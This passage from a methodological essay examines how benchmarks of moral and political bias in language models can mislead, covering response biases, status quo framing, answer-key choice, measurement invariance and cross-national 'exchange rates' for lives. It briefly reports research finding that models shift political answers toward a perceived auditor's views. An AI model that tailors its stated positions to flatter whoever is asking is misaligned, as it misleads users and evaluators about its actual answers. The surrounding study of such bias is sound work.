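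Models also prefer "no" outside dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as people do in surveys, and found that they leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. These models were already a generation old at the time. On the numbered scales that Meyer and colleagues used, by contrast, some models leaned high and others low. A model evidently doesn't have a single value of b for every format. Even the preference for "no" may have several parts, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides it into stance, position, word and verdict.

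If most models say "no" too readily, this shared habit can look like a shared political lean. Such a model looks conservative when asked "Should assisted dying be legal?" and liberal when asked "Should assisted dying be a crime?" On a moral benchmark, it will look permissive if every item begins "Is it wrong to" and strict if every item begins "Is it acceptable to". Omission bias, a preference for inaction, can also look like conservatism, since doing nothing often means leaving the law as it is. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models' preference for inaction included keeping the status quo when the question was whether to legalise a practice.

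### Policies that already exist

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo studied whether language models favor the status quo. In one of their dilemmas, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

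The researchers wrote 24 scenarios involving trade-offs over animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This produced 28,800 responses from six chatbots, which another AI model sorted and one of the researchers spot-checked. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so this is another tendency that models share.

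ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone, 70% and 34%, give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that holds the scenario and the size of the trade-off fixed. The average of the two percentages, 52%, is a rough estimate of how often the chatbots favoured the policies apart from the effect of framing, which moved the figure by 18 points in either direction.

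Some of that movement may be reasonable. Somebody presumably already found an existing policy convincing, and repealing it has drawbacks, so an adviser could sensibly want better reasons to change it than to keep it. The preference for "no" may also explain some of the movement. In the wind turbine example, the staffer asks whether to introduce the pause and then whether to repeal it, and answering "no" to both gives exactly the reported result. The two phrasings of each scenario would separate these explanations only if one phrasing reversed the question, for example by asking whether to keep the pause.

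The effect also depends on the subject. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that it was clearest in policymaking, and ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. This matters for political benchmarks because their questions are about policy. Suppose a test has twenty questions, each about whether to introduce a new protection for animals or minorities. A model that behaved like these chatbots would support about seven of the protections, and a reader might well call it right-wing. If the test described the same protections as existing law and asked whether to keep them, the model would support fourteen and look left-wing.

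The status quo also differs between countries. Allowing abortion up to twelve weeks would change the law in some places and is already the law in others. If a model takes the user's country into account and favors existing law, its answers would be more liberal for users in countries with more liberal laws, and a researcher could easily mistake this for knowledge of local values.

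## How to tell a biased model from a biased benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 200 moral questions with two options each. The majorities in two populations, A and B, agree on 160 of the questions and disagree on the other 40. Model 1 gives the majority answer to 95% of the 160 questions and A's answer to 30 of the 40. Model 2 gives the majority answer to 90% of the 160 questions and A's answer to 16 of the 40.

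| | Shared items correct | Contested items, A's answer | Contested items, B's answer | Score by A's key | Score by B's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 152 | 30 | 10 | 91% | 81% |
| Model 2 | 144 | 16 | 24 | 80% | 84% |

Model 1 scores 11 points higher than Model 2 when the annotators come from group A, but three points lower when they come from group B, even though the models' answers are the same in both cases.

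### Two unknowns in one score

Let s be the share of items on which the populations agree, c the model's accuracy on those items, and l its agreement with the key's population on the rest. Then

score = s·c + (1 − s)·l

By A's key, Model 1 scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. Each item has only two options, so a model that picks A's answer on a share l of the contested items picks B's answer on the remaining 1 − l. Its score by B's key is therefore s·c + (1 − s)(1 − l).

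Even if a researcher knows s, a single score gives one equation with two unknowns. Model 2 scores 80% by A's key. A model that gets every shared item right and sides with B on the rest would also score 80%, and so would one that misses a quarter of the shared items and sides with A on the rest. The first has B's values, while the second has A's values but makes many mistakes.

A key from B supplies the missing equation:

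score by A − score by B = (1 − s)(2l − 1)

score by A + score by B = 2s·c + (1 − s)

Model 1's two scores differ by 0.10, so 2l − 1 = 0.5 and l = 0.75. They add up to 1.72, so c = 0.95.

The difference between the two scores cannot exceed 1 − s, the share of contested items. The French annotators of *Histoires Morales* rejected the original label for 4.2% of the acts labeled bad, so, ties aside, switching to a French key could move a model's score on those acts by at most 4.2 points. Two models swap ranks only if their difference on contested items, multiplied by the share of those items, is greater than their difference on shared items, multiplied by the share of those. In the example, 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 is greater than 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If fewer than an eighth of the items had been contested, Model 1 would have scored higher under both keys.

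### Relabelling by several populations

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) provides the answer keys that this calculation needs. Five annotators from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 online posts as hate or not hate. The majority labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

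Two of the models they tested, both now very old, ranked differently depending on the key. OPT beat Flan-T5 by the American key, 69.3% to 67.5%, but lost by the Singaporean key, 64.1% to 68.2%. On average, two countries disagreed about 21.2% of the posts. If that figure also holds for the United States and Singapore, the equations give Flan-T5 slightly higher accuracy on posts where the two countries agreed (73% against 71%). Where they disagreed, OPT matched the American answer on 62% of posts and Flan-T5 on 48%. So OPT's lead by the American key came from matching American answers on the disputed posts. That lead was only about 28 posts, though, and might not hold in a new sample.

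New annotators also add noise. Lee and colleagues measured this by repeatedly drawing two random groups of five from all 25 annotators of each post. The majority labels of the two groups matched on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for groups from two different countries, so most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between any two small groups. Culture matters more for some pairs of countries, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on only 74.0% of posts, far below the random groups.

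The late 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 80.6% against the American annotators' labels and 74.7% against the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% and 87.1%), so Lee and colleagues conclude that it reflects bias in the model rather than poor labels. They are probably right, but the Singaporean annotators were unanimous on a different set of posts from the Americans, and those posts may be harder. The Singaporean annotators also came from a different recruitment platform and agreed less with one another.

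Relabelling shows that a score depends on the annotators, but not whose labels are better. Occasionally there is a good reason to prefer one set. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for moralising speech, three experts marked an average of 38% of 150 passages as moralising, while two student assistants marked 23–24%. Language models agreed more with the students. The experts knew the project's definition better, so a low score against their labels is probably due to the model rather than the labels. There is no such reason to prefer Croatian labels on care homes over Swedish ones, or the reverse. Relabelling also doesn't change the questions, so any item bias remains.

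### Scoring against the whole spread of opinion

A majority key treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. If population A splits 55–45 on an item and population B splits 45–55, their keys give opposite answers, although the two populations hardly differ. Scoring a model against the full distribution of answers avoids this problem. A model that gives A's majority answer 55% of the time would be at a distance of 0 from A and 0.10 from B, which describes it more fairly than marking it right by one key and wrong by the other.

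This kind of scoring can also reveal faults that a majority key misses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on who should receive scarce resources and, like *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that models and people diverge mainly in contested cases. If a model always picks the recipient that 55% of people favour, a majority key would give it full marks even though the model is far more decisive than people are.

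Estimating how people's answers are distributed takes many annotators. If a population is evenly divided between two options, the share choosing one of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points in a sample of five people and 5 points in a sample of 100. The distance between a model's answer distribution and people's also combines which answer the model favors with how certain it is, as it did for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on OpinionQA.

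The distribution also doesn't show who gave which answer. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained a small language model to predict the moral foundations that 23 annotators saw in 35,108 tweets. Given only the text, the model scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual annotators' labels. A version that also learned each annotator's patterns scored 72.8. Knowing the annotator would not have helped if the disagreements were pure noise. A simpler version, which learned only how readily each person used each label, scored 66.8. So roughly two fifths of the gain came from general habits, such as seldom marking anything as moral, and the rest came from how each annotator read particular tweets.

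### Swapping the parties

A mirrored item keeps the conduct the same and swaps the group. Suppose a model says it is wrong for a protester to shout at a Republican senator who is having dinner with her family, but excuses the shouting when the senator is a Democrat. If the same pattern holds over many such pairs, the model favours one party, and we can tell without an answer key. A tendency to answer "wrong" affects both versions equally, so it can't explain the difference.

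*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) gives models pairs of nearly identical statements about different parties or leaders in India and the United States. The model must choose the more "logically plausible" statement in each pair. The test repeats each prompt three times, varies which party comes first and counts refusals separately.

Mirrored items are harder to interpret when the parties really differ. A model that finds "the Republicans want to cut taxes" more plausible than the same sentence about the Democrats is well informed. The design works best when party should make no difference to the answer, as with the senator's dinner, but asking about plausibility doesn't guarantee that. Mirrored items also detect only favouritism between groups, so they would miss a model that treats both senators fairly but takes one side on every tax question. Anthropic's paired requests are more varied, with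 60 broad categories and nine types of task according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), but they test how well a model helps each side, not which side it takes.

### Changing the form and the asker

Reordering the options and reversing the statements can rule out many response biases. But researchers usually average the results, and an average can conceal these biases, as *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) argues for forced choices between values. After averaging, a model that always picks the first option looks the same as one with balanced values. With little extra work, researchers can also report how often the model keeps its answer when the order changes, which would be 0% for a model that always picks the first option.

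In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale. Rewording the statements changed fewer answers. The researchers also asked 150 Americans to answer both the original and the reworded statements. The people changed some of their answers too, and most of the models were about as consistent as they were.

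A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved to the right when the asker was a conservative Republican. Movement to the right was eight times as large as movement to the left. The paper suggests that models may answer by default as if the auditor leans left, because the models that started further left tended to move further right, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is suggestive, but there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

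Changing the prompts may alter how far a model leans without altering which way it leans. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models to a wide range of prompts. The measures of bias were often unstable, but models trained to follow instructions were generally further left than models without that training.

### People and models with known views

A political test for models should also separate people whose politics are already known. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) checks this by having models vote on real parliamentary motions and placing them on the same map as the parties that voted on them. If the motions did not separate conservative parties from socialist ones, a model's place on the map would be little evidence of its politics. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) makes a similar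 check with individuals. It asks people in Britain and the United States the same moral and political questions as the models, sorts the people by moral outlook, and compares their politics with those of models instructed to hold the same outlook.

The Moral Machine, a game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should spare, does badly on this check. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that people's choices hardly vary with their political views, but that the answers of models told to role-play people with particular political views differed clearly by the assigned view. A researcher who had tried the test only on these models would have concluded that it detects politics, when the differences came from the models' exaggerated picture of partisans.

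Training a model to lean one way is a stronger check on a benchmark than telling the model to play a role, because the researcher knows what text was added in training. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, four with political text and four without, and then gave them the Political Compass test. The political text significantly changed the scores in 24 of 32 comparisons, and the non-political text did so in 26 of 32. The 8 Values questionnaire gave similar results.

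A test that reacts to neutral text as readily as to political text is a poor guide to what caused a change. But these figures count significant shifts without measuring their size, and with 2,693 completed tests even a small shift can be significant. Text about politics also need not push a model in any particular direction. Training on openly partisan text is a fairer trial, and the tests do better there. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers shifted models' orientation with partisan data, and *POW* (2025) reports the same of work by David Rozado, who has tested many chatbots for political bias. Together, the studies suggest that these tests detect real political leanings but also produce many false positives.

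The induced lean needs checking as well. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), seven models wrote 500 articles from assigned ideological positions, and human annotators recognised the intended position in 75% of them. If a test fails to detect a conservative lean in a model that was told to be conservative, the reason may be that the model didn't follow the instruction.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

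A test can pass all these checks on people and still mean something else when a model takes it. Psychologists call the property it needs measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group that takes it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group, and F for the distribution of answers. The equation means that two respondents with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whatever their group. Suppose a person and a model give purity equal weight, but the model disagrees with "I would feel disgusted" because it has learned to deny having feelings. The model will get a lower purity score for a reason unrelated to its morals.

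The usual way to check is to fit a small equation to each item in each group:

answer to item i = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + noise

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait, and αᵢ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. If the loadings match between groups, a one-point difference in the trait has the same effect on the answers in both. Comparing the groups' average scores also requires the αs to match. If one group has a stronger general tendency to agree, its αs are higher and the averages aren't comparable.

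In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in language models as in people. They gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under many different personas. In people, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced this structure, so the researchers concluded that the questionnaire does not measure the same traits in both. These models are long out of date, but newer evidence points the same way. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. Human raters linked this dimension to whether an item describes an inner life and whether it describes something socially desirable. A difference between two models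 on a moral questionnaire might therefore come mostly from how readily each describes itself as having feelings.

Some social scientists think strict invariance is too much to ask. Didenko and colleagues report that Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values that their benchmark uses, rejects the requirement. They also report that when other researchers tested the index on people, only the part on choices such as abortion met the requirement across countries. This is a reason not to hold models to a standard that the index doesn't meet even for people, but it doesn't make the comparisons sounder. Anyone who compares a model with Sweden and Nigeria on this index relies on two doubtful comparisons, one between the countries and one between people and software.

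A practical alternative is to check whether the score predicts anything. Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, as in people, with a correlation of 0.47. They found two other expected relationships, both weaker. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual significance threshold, so none of the three was significant. The scores also failed to predict behaviour in the expected direction. For both sexism and racism, models with worse questionnaire scores tended to behave better in the task used to test that trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote reference letters that praised women for their "warm and generous spirit". The study used only one task for each trait, and counting warm words is a rough measure of sexism. Still, a questionnaire score is of little use to users if it doesn't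 predict what a model writes for them.

### Finding the items that behave differently

Measurement invariance concerns a whole test. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is the same problem in a single item: two groups with equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. To look for it, researchers fit a logistic regression to each item:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

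P is the probability of the keyed answer, θ is the respondent's ability estimated from the test, and g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are zero, P depends only on ability. If β₂ isn't zero, the item is harder for one group at the same ability. If β₃ isn't zero, the size of that gap depends on ability.

On a moral benchmark, "ability" means general agreement with the key. Suppose that, among models with the same θ, those trained mostly on English text choose the keyed answer to the care-home item 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). If β₂ = −1.1 for models trained mostly on Chinese text, and β₃ is zero, their odds are 3 × e^(−1.1), or about 1 to 1, so they choose it about 50% of the time. They agree with the key as often as the other models overall, but less often on the care-home item.

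The method needs plenty of respondents. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applied it to students who took an exam written by a language model and reported a β₂ of 76.61 for one question. Taken literally, this means that one group's odds of answering correctly were about 10³³ times the other's. Such values usually appear when nearly everyone in one group gets the question right, so the regression can't estimate the coefficient reliably. The study also formed its groups by splitting the students on ability, which the equation is supposed to hold constant. Researchers who compare only a dozen models from three companies could easily get similarly unreliable estimates.

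Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, had enough models to try it properly. They gave 102 models 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. In their simpler equation, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, where b is the item's difficulty. To put English and each other language on a common scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder in translation than the anchors predicted.

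They concluded that much of the instability came from particular items, not from a language being harder across the board. Difficulty rankings agreed more between languages for science and medicine (0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for subjects such as business and the humanities (0.56). All the models had under 20 billion parameters, and the work did not test moral judgment. But the same procedure could be used on a translated moral benchmark, where shifts in difficulty between languages might well be larger.

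An item flagged for DIF may still be a good item. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items written for American school tests and found that many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test was meant to cover. Similarly, an item on duties to parents may be flagged because it covers a real part of morality that one group takes more seriously. Deleting it would leave fewer flagged items, but the benchmark would cover less of morality.

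DIF also detects only items that differ from the rest of the test. If every item favours population A to the same degree, members of B get a lower θ and DIF flags no items. Anchor items don't solve this, because they come from the same test.

### A bias that the model and the benchmark share

Suppose that Model 3's raters and the benchmark's annotators all come from A. Model 3 gets 95% of the shared items right and gives A's answer on all 40 contested ones. It scores 96% on A's answer key, the best result so far, but would score only 76% on B's. Asking more annotators from A would confirm the labels, and changing the order of the options would not change the model's answers.

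A similar problem is well documented in image recognition. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and about 6% for ImageNet, a famous collection of photographs.

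Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but it greatly changed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last place to first. The large models had reproduced more of the systematic labelling errors, which had raised their scores under the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from about 3% to 9%.

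The method may explain part of this reversal. On a mislabelled photograph, a model that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one, so a high rank by one set of labels tends to mean a low rank by the other. The algorithm also used ResNet-50's predictions to find the errors and propose corrections, which probably helped similar models. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The finding that large models matched more of the wrong labels is still good evidence that a model and its test can share a fault.

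Rechecking the labels is less useful for moral benchmarks than for image benchmarks. Anyone who looks at a photograph again can see that the "lobster" is a crab, but if the annotators from A look again at the care-home item, they will give the same answer, because it reflects what they believe.

Graders can share a bias with a model too. Khetan and Khetan had three judge models score eight chatbots on ten political traits. The chatbots all got similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.69 to 1.27 points out of 20 for most traits. The chatbots may really be alike, or the judges may overrate the same traits in every chatbot, which would add the same amount to each one's score. Having the judges grade texts with a known lean would help separate these explanations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) prepares such texts by prompting a model to answer the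 same question with a left-wing and a right-wing slant. Another model then checks that the two answers are distinguishable but don't openly advocate a side, although that model could be biased too.

Models with known leanings can expose a shared bias even without annotators from B. A researcher could train one copy of a model towards each side and give both the benchmark. Suppose both get 95% of the shared items right, but one sides with A on 90% of the contested items and the other on 10%. They score 94% and 78%, and the gap shows that the answer key favors A. This only works if the training did no other damage. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* notes that partisan training has also made models worse at spotting misinformation, so a low score might reflect lost ability. Comparing the two copies on uncontested items would help to rule that out.

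### Who chooses the groups

All of this, including the share of contested items, depends on the choice of A and B as the populations to compare. If a researcher adds a group that approves of beating children, an item on beating children becomes contested, and a model that condemns it then counts as taking a side. A researcher who compares countries will find national bias and may miss a difference between old and young. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that a popular leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes merges conflicting values into a single ranking, which could change if different people voted.

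No list of groups is neutral, as the objection says, but researchers can state which groups they chose, publish the score under each group's answer key, and check whether using other groups changes the result. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) shows why it is worth trying other groups. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in ordinary conversation. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally,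 and the larger figure for age is probably real. Splitting the raters only by politics would have made the choice of raters seem much less important than it was.

Sometimes it barely matters whose votes are counted. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), political, age and gender groups all produced almost the same ranking of persuasiveness as the whole sample. The whole sample includes each group's own votes, which somewhat inflates the agreement.

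Varying the groups raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated groupings at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists, so it is better to name the groups before seeing the results. Even with several published scores, the developer still faces its hardest decision. Model 1 scores higher on A's answer key and Model 2 on B's, so a company that wants to release only one must decide whose answers it prefers on the 40 contested questions.

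## Whether moral profiles show a political leaning

Researchers sometimes infer a model's politics from a moral questionnaire that hardly mentions politics. The usual one is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham set out in 2007. They thought earlier moral tests focused too much on harm and fairness, so they added loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers chastity, disgust and the sanctity of life. Respondents say how far they agree with statements about each foundation. One statement about harm describes outrage at seeing a mother slap her child, and one about authority describes a soldier who obeys an order he disagrees with because it is his duty.

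In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals put care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. People often use this finding to argue about language models as follows:

1. Liberals and conservatives have different moral profiles.
2. The model's profile is closer to the liberal one.
3. The questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person.
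4. So the model leans liberal.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, since some people with a typical liberal profile vote conservative.

### American volunteers and other countries

American liberals and conservatives differ fairly widely in their moral profiles. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models Through Moral Foundations Theory* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the 2009 sample of 2,212 volunteers, including 1,174 self-described liberals and 500 self-described conservatives. The paper's figures imply that, on a six-point scale, the conservatives scored about 1.0 point higher than the liberals on purity, 0.8 higher on authority and 0.3 higher on loyalty, but about 0.6 lower on care and 0.7 lower on fairness.

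Inferring political leaning from a moral profile is less reliable outside the United States. The inference assumes that moral traditionalism and right-wing politics go together, but a Polish voter may well want both generous child benefits and a strict abortion law. Political labels also change meaning between countries. In Australia the Liberal Party is the main conservative party, and in France a "libéral" is usually someone who favours free markets.

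*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) compared models with human respondents, including 478 South Koreans. The models' answers were slightly further from the Koreans' than from the Americans' (mean squared errors of 0.859 and 0.808, or typical errors of about 0.93 and 0.90 points). This comparison measures how well models match Koreans, but not whether the Korean left and right disagree about purity as the American left and right do. A moral profile can therefore support the claim that a model resembles American liberals, but a claim about the left in general needs more evidence.

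### Which group the models resemble

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna. The models answered first without an assigned role, then as a liberal or a conservative, and then as 28 invented people, such as a 61-year-old who owns a hardware store in Iowa. The researchers averaged the four models' answers, and the table gives the difference, in points, between these averages and the human groups' answers.

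| Foundation | Default vs liberals | Default vs conservatives | Playing a liberal vs liberals | Playing a conservative vs conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

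The models' default answers were closer to those of liberals on care and fairness and closer to those of conservatives on the other three foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that they match neither group. The models also agreed with the statements for every foundation more than either group did, which may be response bias.

If that bias raised every score by the same amount, subtracting the average difference from each column removes it. After this calculation, which is not in the paper, subtracts 0.88 from the liberal column and 0.70 from the conservative one, the models' profile differs from the liberals' by an average of 0.52 points and from the conservatives' by 0.12. So the second premise seems false for these models, because their default profile has the flatter, conservative shape. But a strong tendency to agree can also flatten a liberal profile, and the models' profile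 is an average over four very different models, so it may not describe any of them.

When asked to play a liberal, the models answered much as real liberals do. Asking them to play a conservative changed little, and those answers differed significantly from the default ones only on fairness. This may only mean that the instruction had little effect, though it could also be a sign that the models are conservative by default. When the models played the invented conservatives, their scores for authority and purity were each about 1.4 points higher than those of real conservatives. The models seem to exaggerate conservatives when given a biography to work from, so their portrayals of conservatives are a poor standard for judging their own politics.

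Münker reached a different result with open-weight models. He gave them a 32-item version of the questionnaire 50 times with no persona and 50 times each in the role of a liberal, a moderate and a conservative. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of human liberals. His main figures, however, measure how far the models' answers were from those of the people they were imitating. The error was 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives, which shows that the models imitated liberals better but not that they give liberal answers by default.

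Münker also stresses how much the answers varied between repetitions. The average variance was 0.150 by default, 0.184 for liberal personas, 0.237 for conservative ones and 0.372 for moderate ones. Much of this pattern comes from one model, Qwen 72B, which had a variance of 1.122 with the moderate persona. Without it, the default and liberal averages are almost equal (0.157 and 0.156), as are the conservative and moderate ones (0.258 and 0.248).

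The variance makes a single run hard to trust, especially one with a persona, but it matters less for an average over 50 runs. A variance of 0.150 gives that average a standard error of only about 0.05 points. Errors that recur in every run are a bigger problem for the average. In Münker's sample prompt, for example, the labels run from 0 to 5 but the instructions call for an answer from 1 to 5, which may have made models less likely to choose "strongly disagree".

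### What the items mean to a chatbot

The third premise, that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people, is doubtful for reasons that apply to most psychological tests of models. The moral foundations items also have problems of their own. For example, an assistant is trained to follow instructions, so it may agree that a soldier should obey orders without having conservative views about the police or the family.

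"Fairness" can mean that everyone gets the same or that people get what they earn, and American liberals and conservatives tend to differ over which matters more. A newer version of the questionnaire therefore measures equality and proportionality separately. A high score on the old fairness scale doesn't show which kind of fairness a model favours.

### Giving a model moral values and watching its politics

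If moral profiles indicate a model's politics, changing its moral values should change its political answers. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* tests this on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The researchers told each model that its answers to a moral questionnaire showed a certain moral outlook, then gave it the Political Compass test. In one condition those answers endorsed a value such as care, and in the other they rejected it. The table shows the average difference between the two conditions on axes from −10 to +10, where positive scores are economically right-wing or authoritarian.

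| Value endorsed instead of rejected | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |

The directions of the shifts fit moral foundations theory. Most shifts were larger when the model had to choose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with that outlook. With this instruction, endorsing authority moved the social score by 9.28 points instead of 6.80.

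Some of the shift may come from the form of the prompt. The prompt for endorsing a value shows the model a list of items marked "agree", which may make it more likely to agree with the next statements too. Agreement probably counts as authoritarian on most of the Compass's social statements. This could explain part of the odd result for utilitarianism, which has no obvious link to authoritarian politics. When the researchers simply told models that they endorsed or rejected utilitarianism, the shifts fell to 1.29 and 1.03. But the social shifts for loyalty, authority and purity grew, so a tendency to agree can't explain those.

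The experiment shows that moral instructions change a model's political answers, but not that its default political answers come from its default moral values. Suppose a model scores +2 on the economic axis when told to reject care and −4 when told to endorse it. The shift is −6 whether the model's default score is −4, −1 or +2. The result might also show only that the model has learned which moral and political views go together in people. It could then give convincingly conservative answers when instructed to, even if its default answers lean the other way.

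Default answers may have other causes too. A developer could train a model to stay neutral on abortion and taxes without changing its answers about cruelty and loyalty, and its moral profile would then look liberal even though its political answers did not. Researchers could get better evidence by measuring many models' default moral and political answers and checking whether they correlate, or by training a model on moral questions alone and then testing its default political answers.

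### Lives from different countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two outcomes instead of answering a questionnaire. For example, a model might choose between saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness and saving some number in another. It had to say which "implied state of the world" it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped and combined the results.

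They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the utility of saving N people:

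U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Mazeika and colleagues treat two groups of lives as equivalent when a model's utilities for them are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that it ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

The ratio depends on how much the model cares about numbers as well as on how much it cares about nationality. If both countries have the same a, then

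American lives per Japanese life = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a)

If the two b's differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10 when a = 1. It rises to about 100 when a = 0.5, because the model's choices then depend less on how many people are saved, and falls to about 3 when a = 2. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference for one country combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives saved.

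### Changing the question about lives

The prompt also leaves out what happens to the people in the other option. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the better one, without assuming that anyone in the other option dies. A rerun of the published code with GPT-4o and the original wording gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When each option also stated that the people in the other group died, the ratio fell to 1.7. The same change cut the number of Christian lives per atheist life from 5.9 to 1.4. The countries and religions stayed in the same order. Letting a model reason before it chooses also brings the ratios much closer to 1.

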